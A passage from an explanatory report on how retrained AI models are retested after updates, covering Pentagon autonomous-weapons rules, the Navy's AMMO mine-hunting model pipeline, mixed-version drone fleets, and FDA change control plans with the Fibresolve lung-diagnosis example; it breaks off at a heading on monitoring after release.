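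For systems with AI, the directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the autonomy algorithms on new input data. Before the senior officials approve fielding, they must verify that reprogramming is fast enough to correct unintended behaviour in time. The directive doesn't specify a number of hours or days. The Patriot fix took twice as long to deliver as to write, so a useful test would have to include delivery. A faster correction also leaves less time to check that it hasn't broken something else.

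### Retrained models and the state matrix

The state matrix suits handwritten code, which usually has explicit modes and conditions for moving between them that an engineer can list. A learned model can change a weapon's behaviour without altering the listed modes or conditions.

Suppose the drone moves from Search to Attack when its model gives an object a score of at least 0.95 for being a radar vehicle. Call the scoring function f. Retraining replaces f with f′. The matrix still has a 1 for Search to Attack, because the drone can still make that move. But objects now trigger an attack when f′(x) ≥ 0.95 instead of when f(x) ≥ 0.95, and the two sets of objects may differ in ways nobody intended.

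For example, the old model might mistake 1 civilian lorry in 10,000 for a radar vehicle, and the new one 1 in 2,000. If the drone searches an area with 40 lorries and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 0.4 percent to 2 percent. The new model could still have a better average score if it recognises more real radar vehicles.

The definition of an operating state is broad enough to include the model itself. But then every retraining would create a new state, even if the change was harmless, and the matrix would no longer help testers decide how much to test. A more practical reading, which the wording allows but does not require, is that retraining "revises" the Search state, which would call for tailored tests of searching.

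The basic check after every change does apply to a retrained model. Its usefulness depends on what counts as a critical safety feature, which the directive does not define. An abort button clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether the rate at which a model mistakes lorries for radar vehicles does.

The wider monitoring duty closes much of this gap. The military branch that owns a weapon must work with the test director and the research under secretary to arrange monitoring that identifies when changes in design or environment call for more tests. The monitoring is meant to maintain enough confidence that the weapon will continue to avoid unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. Because this purpose concerns what the weapon does, regardless of its internal states, the duty covers retrained models, drift and new decoys. It could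 also have applied to Patriot. A state matrix would have shown no change, since Patriot was doing the same job in its hundredth hour as in its first, but monitoring could have picked up a change in use when the Army decided to keep batteries in one place for days.

This duty is weak because it has no fixed trigger. Someone has to notice the change and decide that it matters. The directive also doesn't set a maximum error rate, so "sufficient confidence" has no exact meaning. Officials evidently knew that such limits were missing, because the directive lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the topics for the department's research.

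### More detailed procedures for learned models

Many of the practical details are in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which took effect that December. It covers AI-enabled systems, armed or not. It notes that training twice on the same data can produce different models, which is a good reason to test the model that will go into the weapon.

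The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. The set must share no examples with the training data and must include unfamiliar conditions. This prevents developers from tuning a model to the test, on purpose or by accident. Such tuning becomes harder to prevent over many releases, because if developers learn the score each time and keep whatever raised it, their models will gradually fit the hidden data. The manual has the set grow over time, which should help if testers add enough new examples.

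The set may also need to be very large. By the same calculation as in the ghost-braking example, testers would have to try the drone on about 30,000 lorries without a mistake to be 95 percent confident that its error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The set would need enough lorries in each important kind of terrain and weather.

Several other requirements deal directly with changes after fielding:

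- Programme managers must write down in advance which events will trigger new operational tests. New sensors, new data feeds and a changing threat are among the reasons for measuring performance again.
- Test plans must state when and how often developers train each model and which regression tests follow. They must also track versions of both the data and the models.
- Testers must support timely detection of drift, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

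Written triggers for retesting improve on the directive's general duty because a programme manager can't decide afterwards that an inconvenient change was too small to require retesting. However, the manual lets each programme choose its own triggers, so their quality will vary.

Returning to an earlier version helps when an update caused the problem, but not when the world has changed, since the old model is no better at recognizing a new decoy. It can also fail if engineers have replaced a sensor in the meantime.

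The manual calls for testing each model together with the rest of the system, and for testing any effects of compressing a model to fit smaller computers. The depth-model experiments by Wu and colleagues showed that integrated tests are particularly important after an update.

As issued in 2024, the manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The plan was to extend it once test procedures for these methods had matured, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so. The gap matters because engineers commonly use reinforcement learning to teach drones to manoeuvre. The directive does not exclude these methods, so a weapon that uses them must still meet Section 3, but its testers cannot rely on the manual for how to do it.

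### Fewer testers and faster software

The rule depends heavily on the test director's judgement, so the size of the director's office affects how well the rule works. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 people, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

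In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, specify criteria for testing and give the same office more responsibility. The office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, where testers could find problems that no test had anticipated. At the same time, it urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

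The department expects automation to handle more of the testing. Its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), issued under the new secondary name Department of War, took effect on 8 September and covers nearly all the department's software. The test director must require testers to watch development from early on and to work with the automated pipelines developers use to build and release software. Testers must also accept automated test results and data from real use as evidence if they are realistic enough.

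This approach suits regression tests, which a computer can repeat at every release. It is less useful for finding out how a weapon behaves against an enemy trying to fool it. A small office may also struggle to judge whether thousands of automated results are realistic.

The instruction also has rules for code written with AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must treat such code as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews as code written by people. A human must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. If AI greatly increases the number of changes, these reviewers could become a bottleneck or start to approve changes with less care.

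Developers must also record which models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test the software. These records are useful in change impact analysis. If someone later finds that a coding model tends to insert a particular error, engineers can look up which releases it helped write.

In October 2026, GAO, the audit office that investigated the Patriot failure, published a review of the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons for recognising targets or seeing through camouflage. Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines.

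### Too slow, too weak or too narrow

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published revision. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) described the order as a sweeping revision of the previous administration's limits on military AI.

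Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay is dangerous too. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS, a Washington think tank, warn that Russia is already using fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learning from every engagement. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) note that European forces have typically taken 10 to 20 years to acquire a system, while its AI models may need updates within hours. They propose work on incremental certification, which would renew approval in steps as the software changes.

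Counter-drone weapons are under particular pressure to move quickly. In October 2026, Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on them. A spokesperson for the responsible task force then said that the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast ..." (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). A later memo aimed to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding such weapons.

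These complaints apply more to purchasing procedures than to Section 3. The section sets no minimum waiting period and already calls for automated tests wherever feasible. Many counter-drone weapons that protect bases under an operator's supervision are probably also exempt from the senior review. Weakening the duty to retest might therefore save little time, and it would remove a check on the frequent updates its critics want.

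Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised a similar concern in a letter to Hegseth, asking how the department would reduce the risks to American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or sped up fielding.

Other critics think the existing rules are too weak. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Outsiders also have few ways to check how the Pentagon applies it. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no programme had met the conditions or the department had granted waivers. Four years later, the Pentagon refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A spokesperson said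 the directive was a way to ensure that the department could field such weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully.

Commentators also disagree about which systems the rule should cover. Bondar and Mande argue that people apply the definition of an autonomous weapon mainly to drones and munitions, and overlook the software that combines sensor data, chooses targets and assigns drones to them. They want the definition to include any software that can select and engage targets without an operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers a more modest update. If targeting software does not count as part of a weapon system, its owners could change how it picks targets for hundreds of drones without having to retest it under Section 3, even though the same change inside a single drone would require tests.

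## Drones that get new models between missions

The US Navy searches for sea mines with unarmed underwater drones, which the Pentagon's retesting rule probably doesn't cover. The drones' mistakes can still sink ships, since crews may sail through water a drone has searched. The hardware changes slowly. The Navy sent its first MK 18 Mod 2 drones to the Middle East in 2012, and it can now give MK 18 drones a new recognition model in about a week.

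The model searches sonar images for objects that look like mines. In 2022 the Navy began Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. Verdict (2024) reported that the Navy and DIU were worried about models that were inaccurate and slow to adapt. The officer leading the project told Bloomberg in 2024 that an object on sand looks different from the same object on rock or among debris. A model trained in one sea may therefore do badly in another.

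### How the update loop works

1. The drone surveys an area, and its crew recovers the sonar data.
2. People label the objects in the images as mines or as harmless things such as fish traps. One tool groups similar images so that developers can find new kinds of target faster, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, a catalogue entry.
3. Developers retrain the model on the enlarged collection. They include Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Edwards, in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*.
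4. Engineers validate the new model and record its lineage, meaning the data and earlier models it came from. Both tasks appear in slides by Chen (2025), a Navy captain.
5. Software compresses the model and converts it for the drone's small onboard computer.
6. The model goes from the cloud to a forward base and then to the drone. Bloomberg reported that the Navy can also send it remotely when a drone surfaces, whereas crews previously had to take the drone out of the sea.

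Labelling the recovered data is difficult because a label is unconfirmed until a diver or a camera has inspected the object, and crews have little reason to inspect something that neither the model nor a sailor noticed. The data therefore contain many corrected false alarms but few of the mines that everyone missed. To count misses, the Navy needs places where it already knows the position of every mine.

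Navies lay practice minefields for this purpose. Reed (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Underwater Battlespace*, writes that a model typically needs thousands of examples of each object and reliably finds only shapes it has already seen. Reed, whose employer SeeByte sells such models, reports that the best ones recognise four types of mine in simple surroundings, with about as many false alarms as a highly trained human team. The models do worse on complicated seabeds, where a person still has to assess the data.

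Developers have the fewest sonar images of an enemy's newest mines. They can add simulated images, and NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, is developing a simulated drone sonar partly for this purpose. The reliability of tests on these images depends on how accurately the simulator reproduces real sonar.

Conversion can change a model's answers too. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI* describes software that shrinks models to a fraction of their size "with minimal accuracy loss". One common method stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32, which would reduce an 80-megabyte model to 20 megabytes. The rounding matters most for objects the model was already unsure about, such as a half-buried mine. Engineers therefore need to repeat the tests on the converted model, even if the original passed them.

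### From six months to a few days

The best-known figure about AMMO is a 97 percent cut in update time, from six months to a few days, reported in Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. It comes from an Integrated Battle Problem, a Navy exercise, in autumn 2023, where staff collected sonar data, trained models to recognise a wider range of threats and returned the models to the drones' operators. The published accounts don't show how many days of the update went to testing.

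In April 2026 the Navy awarded a production contract to Domino Data Lab, the company that supplies AMMO's main software platform. The Department of War's *Contracts for April 22, 2026* (2026) lists a firm commitment of only $16.6 million, for the first year. Four optional years could extend the work to April 2031 and bring the total to $99.7 million, close to the $100 million reported in headlines.

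A Reuters report linked the contract to Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz (Stone, 2026, *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines*). Domino's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, told Reuters that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for the Iranian mines in a week rather than a year. A Navy spokesman had no immediate comment.

In Robinson's example, both the mines and the seabed would change, so most evidence from the Baltic would no longer apply. In May 2019 the Navy tested Knifefish, another mine-hunting drone, near Boston harbour. The waters resembled those where developers had trained its recognition software, and the test mines included types used in development. DOT&E's *Knifefish UUV*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office, concluded that testers could not judge how well the system would work in unfamiliar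 surroundings. Similarly, the Navy would not know how well a model retrained for Hormuz would work there unless it tested the model in similar water against realistic copies of Iranian mines.

The retrained model should also still recognise Russian mines. In 2023 the Navy asked companies for algorithms that could learn in the field "without affecting prior performance", according to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*. The Navy told one bidder that it did not expect algorithms to work on data they were not trained on. This limit is sensible, but someone has to enforce it when a drone moves to a new sea.

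None of the published accounts of AMMO cited here gives a rate of missed mines or false alarms before and after an update. Secrecy may be one reason, since the full Knifefish results are classified. Bloomberg reported that the software halved search times and that some missions took two days less with ten fewer sailors, but a model that missed more mines could also save time. In Domino Data Lab's *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, Commodore Shaun Lieb said the Navy updated its models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance", but there are no figures to support this.

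Measuring a change in accuracy takes a lot of data. In a contest for systems that find mines on the seabed, the Defense Innovation Unit preferred entrants to classify at least 60 percent of mines correctly. Suppose an update lowered a system's rate from 60 to 50 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, testers would need nearly 400 mines for each version if they tested the two separately. They could use fewer by running both versions on the same recordings, which would also reveal negative flips, the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

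The Navy's incentives favour speed. Under its AI strategy of July 2026, it tracks the time from raw data to an operational effect, as Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains. A programme that skipped a week of tests would score better on that measure.

### Units that are seldom connected

AMMO's drones come back after a mission, so their crews can regularly read the drones' data and install new models. Other systems spend weeks at sea, in storage or in places where an enemy jams the radio. Even a mine-hunting drone is mostly out of contact while it works, because radio waves hardly travel through seawater. Knifefish, for example, can use its satellite link only at the surface.

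Nobody can watch a model's performance live under these conditions. AMMO includes a tool that detects drift in images, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Fiddler Labs*, but developers can analyse only the data they have received. A warning comes a day late after a one-day mission, and by the end of a month-long mission the drone may have searched a whole strait with a model that no longer suits it. Advice to stop using the model must then reach the drone or its crew, and could arrive too late, as the Patriot fix did.

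Slow connections also make installation easy to interrupt. An older Iridium satellite link carries about 2,400 bits per second, so a 20-megabyte model would take more than 18 hours to arrive. If the drone dives or loses power partway through, it could be left with an incomplete model. Operators face the same wait for a connection when they roll back a bad update.

### How old the software in such a fleet would be

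In a hypothetical fleet, units connect at random, once every 30 days on average, and the maker sends out a release every 14 days. The chance that a unit has not connected within t days is e^(−t/30). Fourteen days after a release, 63 percent of the units still lack it, and after 28 days 39 percent do. The share with the newest release rises from zero to 37 percent just before the next one replaces it, and averages 1 − (30/14)(1 − e^(−14/30)), or about 20 percent, over the 14 days.

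| Release on the unit | Average share of the fleet | Share just before the next release |
|---|---|---|
| Newest | 20% | 37% |
| One behind | 30% | 23% |
| Two behind | 19% | 15% |
| Three or more behind | 31% | 25% |

Sending releases more often would hardly help this fleet, but connecting the units more often would make their software much newer. With a release every 7 days, only 11 percent of units would run the newest one on average, and the average age of the installed software, counted from its release date, would fall from 37 days to 33.5. If the units instead connected every 15 days and releases stayed 14 days apart, the average age would fall to 22 days.

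The same delay applies to a recall. If the maker finds a fault in a release 14 days after issuing it and withdraws it, 37 percent of the fleet will already have it. Two weeks later, 23 percent of the fleet will still be running it.

This is a mixed-version fleet, a set of similar units that run different releases at the same time. A maker that tests only its newest release covers only a fifth of the fleet. It has to keep track of seven releases to cover 95 percent of the units on average. A safety claim that depends on the newest model's lower error rate does not yet hold for the fleet, because the fleet's error rate is an average over all the releases in use.

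Drones that work together create more combinations to test. Two units chosen at random would run different releases about 80 percent of the time. Seven releases form 28 possible pairs, counting pairs of the same release. If the fleet also has three types of sonar, the number rises to 231. An older drone may mark an object as a rock while a newer one marks it as a mine. The software that merges their maps needs a rule for such conflicts, and testing each drone alone would not reveal a bad rule.

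Testing every pair of releases together is seldom practical. The maker can test the newest release with each older one, keep the format of shared messages stable, and bar drones from joint missions if their releases are too far apart. It also has to test updating to the newest release from each older one, because a drone that has missed five updates will jump straight to the sixth. All this depends on knowing which release each drone is running. AMMO has version-tracking tools from Weights & Biases, but a central record can only show what a drone was running when it last connected.

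### Building safeguards into the unit

If engineers can't reach a drone quickly, the drone has to enforce some of the limits itself. Digital signatures are the usual first step. The maker signs each release with a secret key, and the drone uses the matching public key to check that the file is complete and unaltered. The signature doesn't show whether the model works well or suits that drone's sonar. The maker can include a signed list of compatible hardware so the drone can check that the model suits its sonar.

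Two storage slots protect against a failed installation. The drone keeps running the model in one slot while it writes the new one to the other. It then restarts with the new model, runs a self-test and returns to the old slot if the test fails. Many Android phones have updated this way since 2016. The self-test catches a model that crashes, but it can easily miss rare errors. If a fault affects one image in 1,000, a test on 100 stored images has about a 10 percent chance of revealing it.

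An enemy could try to reinstall an old release that has a known weakness, and its signature would still be valid. Engineers therefore often make drones refuse any version older than the current one, but that also blocks deliberate rollbacks. One solution is for the maker to sign the old model again under a new version number, though the drone has to connect to receive it.

An expiry date limits how long a unit can keep using an approval that nobody has renewed. Srivastava proposed such dates for individual pieces of evidence, and the same idea could apply to a drone's permission to operate. At any given time, 37 percent of units in the invented fleet have gone more than 30 days without contact, 14 percent more than 60 days and 5 percent more than 90. A 30-day limit would disable over a third of the fleet, possibly in the middle of a war, while a 90-day limit would allow a lot of drift.

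Gradual limits are less drastic. A mine-hunting drone with a new model might be allowed to decide by itself which objects to ignore. After 30 days a sailor would have to review its images, and after 90 days the drone would only collect them. The drone would remain useful, and people would take back the decisions for which the evidence had become too old.

Age is only a rough guide, because a model can be out of date on its first day in a new sea. An onboard check for unfamiliar input, like SMIRK's, can send strange images to a person. This works well for an unfamiliar seabed but is less reliable for a new mine that looks like an ordinary rock, because the check may not flag the image as unfamiliar.

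The Pentagon has also paid for work on the connection problem. Its Project Common Operational Database is meant to let uncrewed craft operate with poor or no connections, and three companies met the project's goals in 2024, according to ExecutiveGov's *Defense Innovation Unit Announces Results of Maritime AI Project*.

### Software changes near the front in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone units put speed ahead of a formal release process. Many have workshops near the front, where technicians adapt small drones to new Russian jamming, and they report problems directly to manufacturers, who send back revised versions. Some drones now carry models that keep tracking a target after jamming has cut the pilot's link. Reed writes that adaptation cycles in modern conflicts have shrunk to as little as 28 days, but does not name a specific conflict.

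Ukraine's defence ministry approves types of drone for military use through a procedure called codification. When a workshop later changes the software outside the manufacturer's release process, which is called a field modification, the unit has to do much of the checking. A test flight can show that the drone still flies and responds to its pilot. Daily use then provides quick evidence about common failures. If a unit flies 50 drones a day and an update raises the share that lose their targets from 30 to 50 percent, the crews will probably notice within days.

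A unit may not see a rare failure before the next update. Suppose a new version attacks the wrong object once in 5,000 flights. At 50 flights a day, the unit would have only a 24 percent chance of seeing this happen in the 28 days before the next version arrives and the count starts again. Units could learn faster by pooling their records, provided that they ran the same software and recorded the version used on each mission.

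## Medical AI: approving future changes in advance

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States have far less freedom to change their software than a drone workshop near the front line. The FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). By June 2026 the agency had authorised about 1,450 devices with AI, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology.

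Most AI medical devices carry moderate risk and reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the predicate. Ordinarily, the maker must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, and a change that affects their safety or effectiveness even slightly generally requires a supplement to that approval.

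This rule suits devices that seldom change. A company that wants to retrain a model twice a year may have to file twice a year or keep the model locked while patients and scanners change.

Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA can now authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with a device. The plan lists future changes and the tests each must pass. A change that follows the plan needs no further submission. The device must keep its intended use, and FDA can set performance requirements for the changed versions. FDA describes the section as "self-executing", so makers could use it without waiting for new regulations. The section covers only the maker's own changes, so it excludes insulin pumps that users have altered.

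### The three parts of a plan

FDA's current advice, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), applies to all the main routes to market and includes a decision flowchart, as the lawyers Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). As in the December 2024 version, a plan has three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The advice is not binding, and makers can take another approach if it meets the law.

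The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance expected after it. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another brand of scanner, and adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether software or people will install the changes. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning.

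A plan can include local changes, such as tuning a model to one hospital's patients. The maker would then be deliberately creating a mixed-version fleet, and tests of one hospital's version might provide little evidence about another's.

The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and check each change. It has four components:

- **Data management:** how the maker will collect and label new data, and keep the test data away from the developers.
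- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as observed drift.
- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance. The maker compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version.
- **Update procedures:** how the maker will install the change, inform users and monitor the results. FDA also asks whether there are criteria for a rollback.

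The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change separately, then how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. Nobody did this for the Nimrod's hot-air duct, cooling pack and refuelling equipment. A PCCP makes this easier because the list of changes is short and known from the start, although unlisted changes can still interact with listed ones.

### A change inside the plan and one outside it

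Before changing a device that has a plan, the maker checks whether the plan lists the change and whether it has followed the protocol.

| Proposed change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Listed, and made according to the protocol | The maker records the change and releases it without a new submission |
| Listed, but made or tested differently | The maker will probably need a new submission |
| Not listed | The ordinary rule applies, so a significant change needs a new submission |

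Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. A maker that wants to change the plan will usually need a new submission.

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new model must produce significantly fewer of them, while its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. FDA uses letters in place of numbers, but if, for example, the original detected 90 percent of unstable patients and the margin were 2 points, the maker would have to show that the new model detected more than 88 percent.

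In FDA's first scenario, the retrained model meets both conditions, so the maker updates the label, tells users and releases the model. In the second, retraining leaves both measures unchanged, but the maker notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The change needs a new submission because the plan contains no methods for testing predictions. A doctor may also act differently on a forecast than on an alarm about a patient's present state, so evidence for the alarm does not validate the forecast.

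### Fibresolve, version 1 to version 2

Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), provides a published example of an update under a PCCP. IPF scars the lungs, and doctors have to distinguish it from more than 200 other lung diseases. When scans are inconclusive, patients may need a surgical biopsy, which carries a risk of death. FDA authorised Fibresolve with a PCCP in 2024, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update.

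Version 1 uses only a chest computed tomography (CT) scan, which a neural network analyses in three dimensions. Version 2 keeps this network and adds a second one, a vision transformer, which relates all regions of the scan to each other. The second network also receives the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). Version 2 combines the two networks' outputs, but uses version 1 alone if the patient's age, sex or forced vital capacity is missing.

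The maker, IMVARIA, trained the new network on the same group of more than 2,000 patients as version 1. The extra information was available for 63 percent of the training cases. The test set consisted of 300 other patients from two US centres and had already been used to test version 1 in the PUFAIR study. Of the 300, 83 had IPF. Surgical tissue was available for about 95 percent, which makes the diagnoses unusually reliable.

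The plan required version 2 to meet the same fixed minimums as version 1: sensitivity above 30 percent and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly classifies) above 80 percent. Version 2 also had to pass a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new version is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, here 10 percentage points.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
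|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with thin-slice scans | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Specificity, same 137 patients | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

Fibresolve is meant for thin-slice scans. Across all 300 patients, the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, and the interval for specificity ran from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 3.7. Version 2 therefore passed the non-inferiority test comfortably, but the results don't establish that it is better.

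The two versions disagreed on ten patients. Since version 2 classified six more patients correctly, it must have corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones, which are negative flips. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11 percent of the time. For 29 of the 300 patients, lung capacity was not on record, so version 2 fell back on version 1. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8 percent of IPF cases.

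The fixed minimum for sensitivity was stricter than the 10-point margin suggests. If IMVARIA applied it to all 83 patients with IPF, at the usual 5 percent significance level, version 2 had to detect IPF in at least 33 of them to show that its sensitivity exceeded 30 percent. Version 1 had detected it in 34, so version 2 could miss at most one more patient than version 1 did.

IMVARIA staff co-wrote the study, so the company was evaluating its own product. They argue that testing both versions on one set of known cases is far more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision, and that patients get improvements sooner. This is a fair argument for a modest change like this one. But they acknowledge that the study is not an independent validation, because it reuses the PUFAIR patients. The cases date from 2005 to 2018, so even a perfect result would leave some doubt about performance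 on today's patients and scanners.

### Few devices have a plan

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices they found, 43 (5.4 percent) had such a plan. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023. Eglovitch (2026) reports these results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

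The researchers also checked the information about each plan for four elements. They found a list of modifications for 90 percent of the plans, a modification protocol for 83 percent, a user notification scheme for 74 percent and an impact assessment for 72 percent. They found all four for 72 percent. Among the plans with a notification scheme, 70 percent relied on changes to labels or instructions, while only 30 percent included direct messages to users. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions could easily miss that the software has changed.

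The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* (2026) covers FDA's records through April 2026 and counts 870 different radiology devices, of which 34 had plans. The reviewers scored each plan's public documentation from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. They found no public summary that included continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. For 9 of the 34 devices, FDA's database disagreed with the device's own summary, so the number of plans is uncertain. The reviewers found 37 AI devices with plans across all medical fields, fewer than the 43 that Dabek's team counted over a shorter period.

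The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, test methods and performance requirements, but makers can withhold trade secrets. A hospital may therefore know that its software can change, but not how much accuracy the plan allows it to lose.

The reasons for low use are unclear. Dabek and colleagues called it a possible "missed opportunity" and wrote that "unidentified barriers" remain. They found that makers with different levels of experience had obtained plans, which suggests that inexperience is not the main obstacle. Timing is probably part of the reason. FDA issued its first final guidance only in December 2024, and in 2025 it cleared 22 of the 34 radiology devices with plans.

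The design of the rule may matter too. A maker has to describe future changes precisely enough for FDA to judge them, often before it knows what its next model will look like. If it guesses wrong, it has to file a new submission anyway. A maker that intends only small changes gains nothing from a plan, because small changes don't require a submission. FDA recently denied a petition to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The exemption would have removed much of the reason to write a plan for that software.

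### Passing by luck, and losing accuracy in small steps

Even under a well-written plan, a bad update can pass if the maker tests enough candidates. Suppose a candidate model's true sensitivity is below the original's by exactly the permitted margin. It will pass a non-inferiority test at the 5 percent level one time in twenty. If developers try ten such candidates, each on a separate test set, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With twenty candidates, it is about 64 percent.

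The chance is lower on a single shared test set because similar models make many of the same mistakes. But as with the Pentagon's hidden test data, models gradually fit a test set that developers reuse, and testing again on the same patients cannot expose a lucky pass. FDA therefore asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will prevent developers from learning too much about it. Under the guidance, a maker must not release a change that fails its tests, but may test again if an investigation shows the failure had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting makes sense if, say, someone loaded the wrong files, but a maker under pressure could look for such an excuse whenever a model fails.

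The most reliable remedy is fresh test data, but this is slow to collect for a disease like IPF. The PUFAIR patients waited a median of 213 days from first assessment to final diagnosis. A faster option is to tell developers only whether a model passed and to limit the number of attempts. The maker can also make each test stricter. If it plans ten tests and allows each a 0.5 percent chance of wrongly passing a model, the chance of any wrong pass is at most 5 percent. However, it then needs more patients to approve a good model. Reusing PUFAIR once for Fibresolve probably did little harm, but the same 300 patients would be weaker evidence for a sixth version.

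Even when every test uses fresh patients, small permitted losses can add up if the maker compares each version only with the one before, as with repeated changes to a weapon.

A hypothetical device detects 90 percent of patients with a disease. Each update's sensitivity must stay within 3 percentage points of the previous version's, and each update truly lowers it by 1 point. After k updates, the sensitivity is s₀ − kd, where s₀ is the first version's sensitivity and d is the loss per update. If each test uses 1,000 new patients with the disease, and successive versions disagree on 4 percent of them, each update has about a 94 percent chance of passing.

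| Updates | True sensitivity | Loss since previous version | Loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 3 | 87% | 1 point | 3 points |
| 5 | 85% | 1 point | 5 points |
| 10 | 80% | 1 point | 10 points |

The chance that all ten updates pass is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54 percent. By then the device misses 200 patients in 1,000 instead of 100, although each test allowed a loss of at most 3 points. If the maker also compared each version with the original, the third update would have only a 5 percent chance of passing, because the total loss would have reached the 3-point margin.

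FDA's advice to compare each new version with both the original and the last one therefore closes most of this gap. A fixed minimum like Fibresolve's also helps, since it doesn't move when the device gets worse. Section 515C adds a similar safeguard by requiring competitors that use a device as their predicate to compare their products with the version FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan. However, once FDA has cleared a modified device in a later submission, that version can become a predicate too, so the point of comparison can move gradually from one submission to the next.

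Comparing updates with the original can also block useful ones. An update might perform much better on today's patients but slightly worse on those in an old test set. A rule that forbids any drop in performance on the old set would reject it, as happened in a recent experiment with brain scans.

### Monitoring after release

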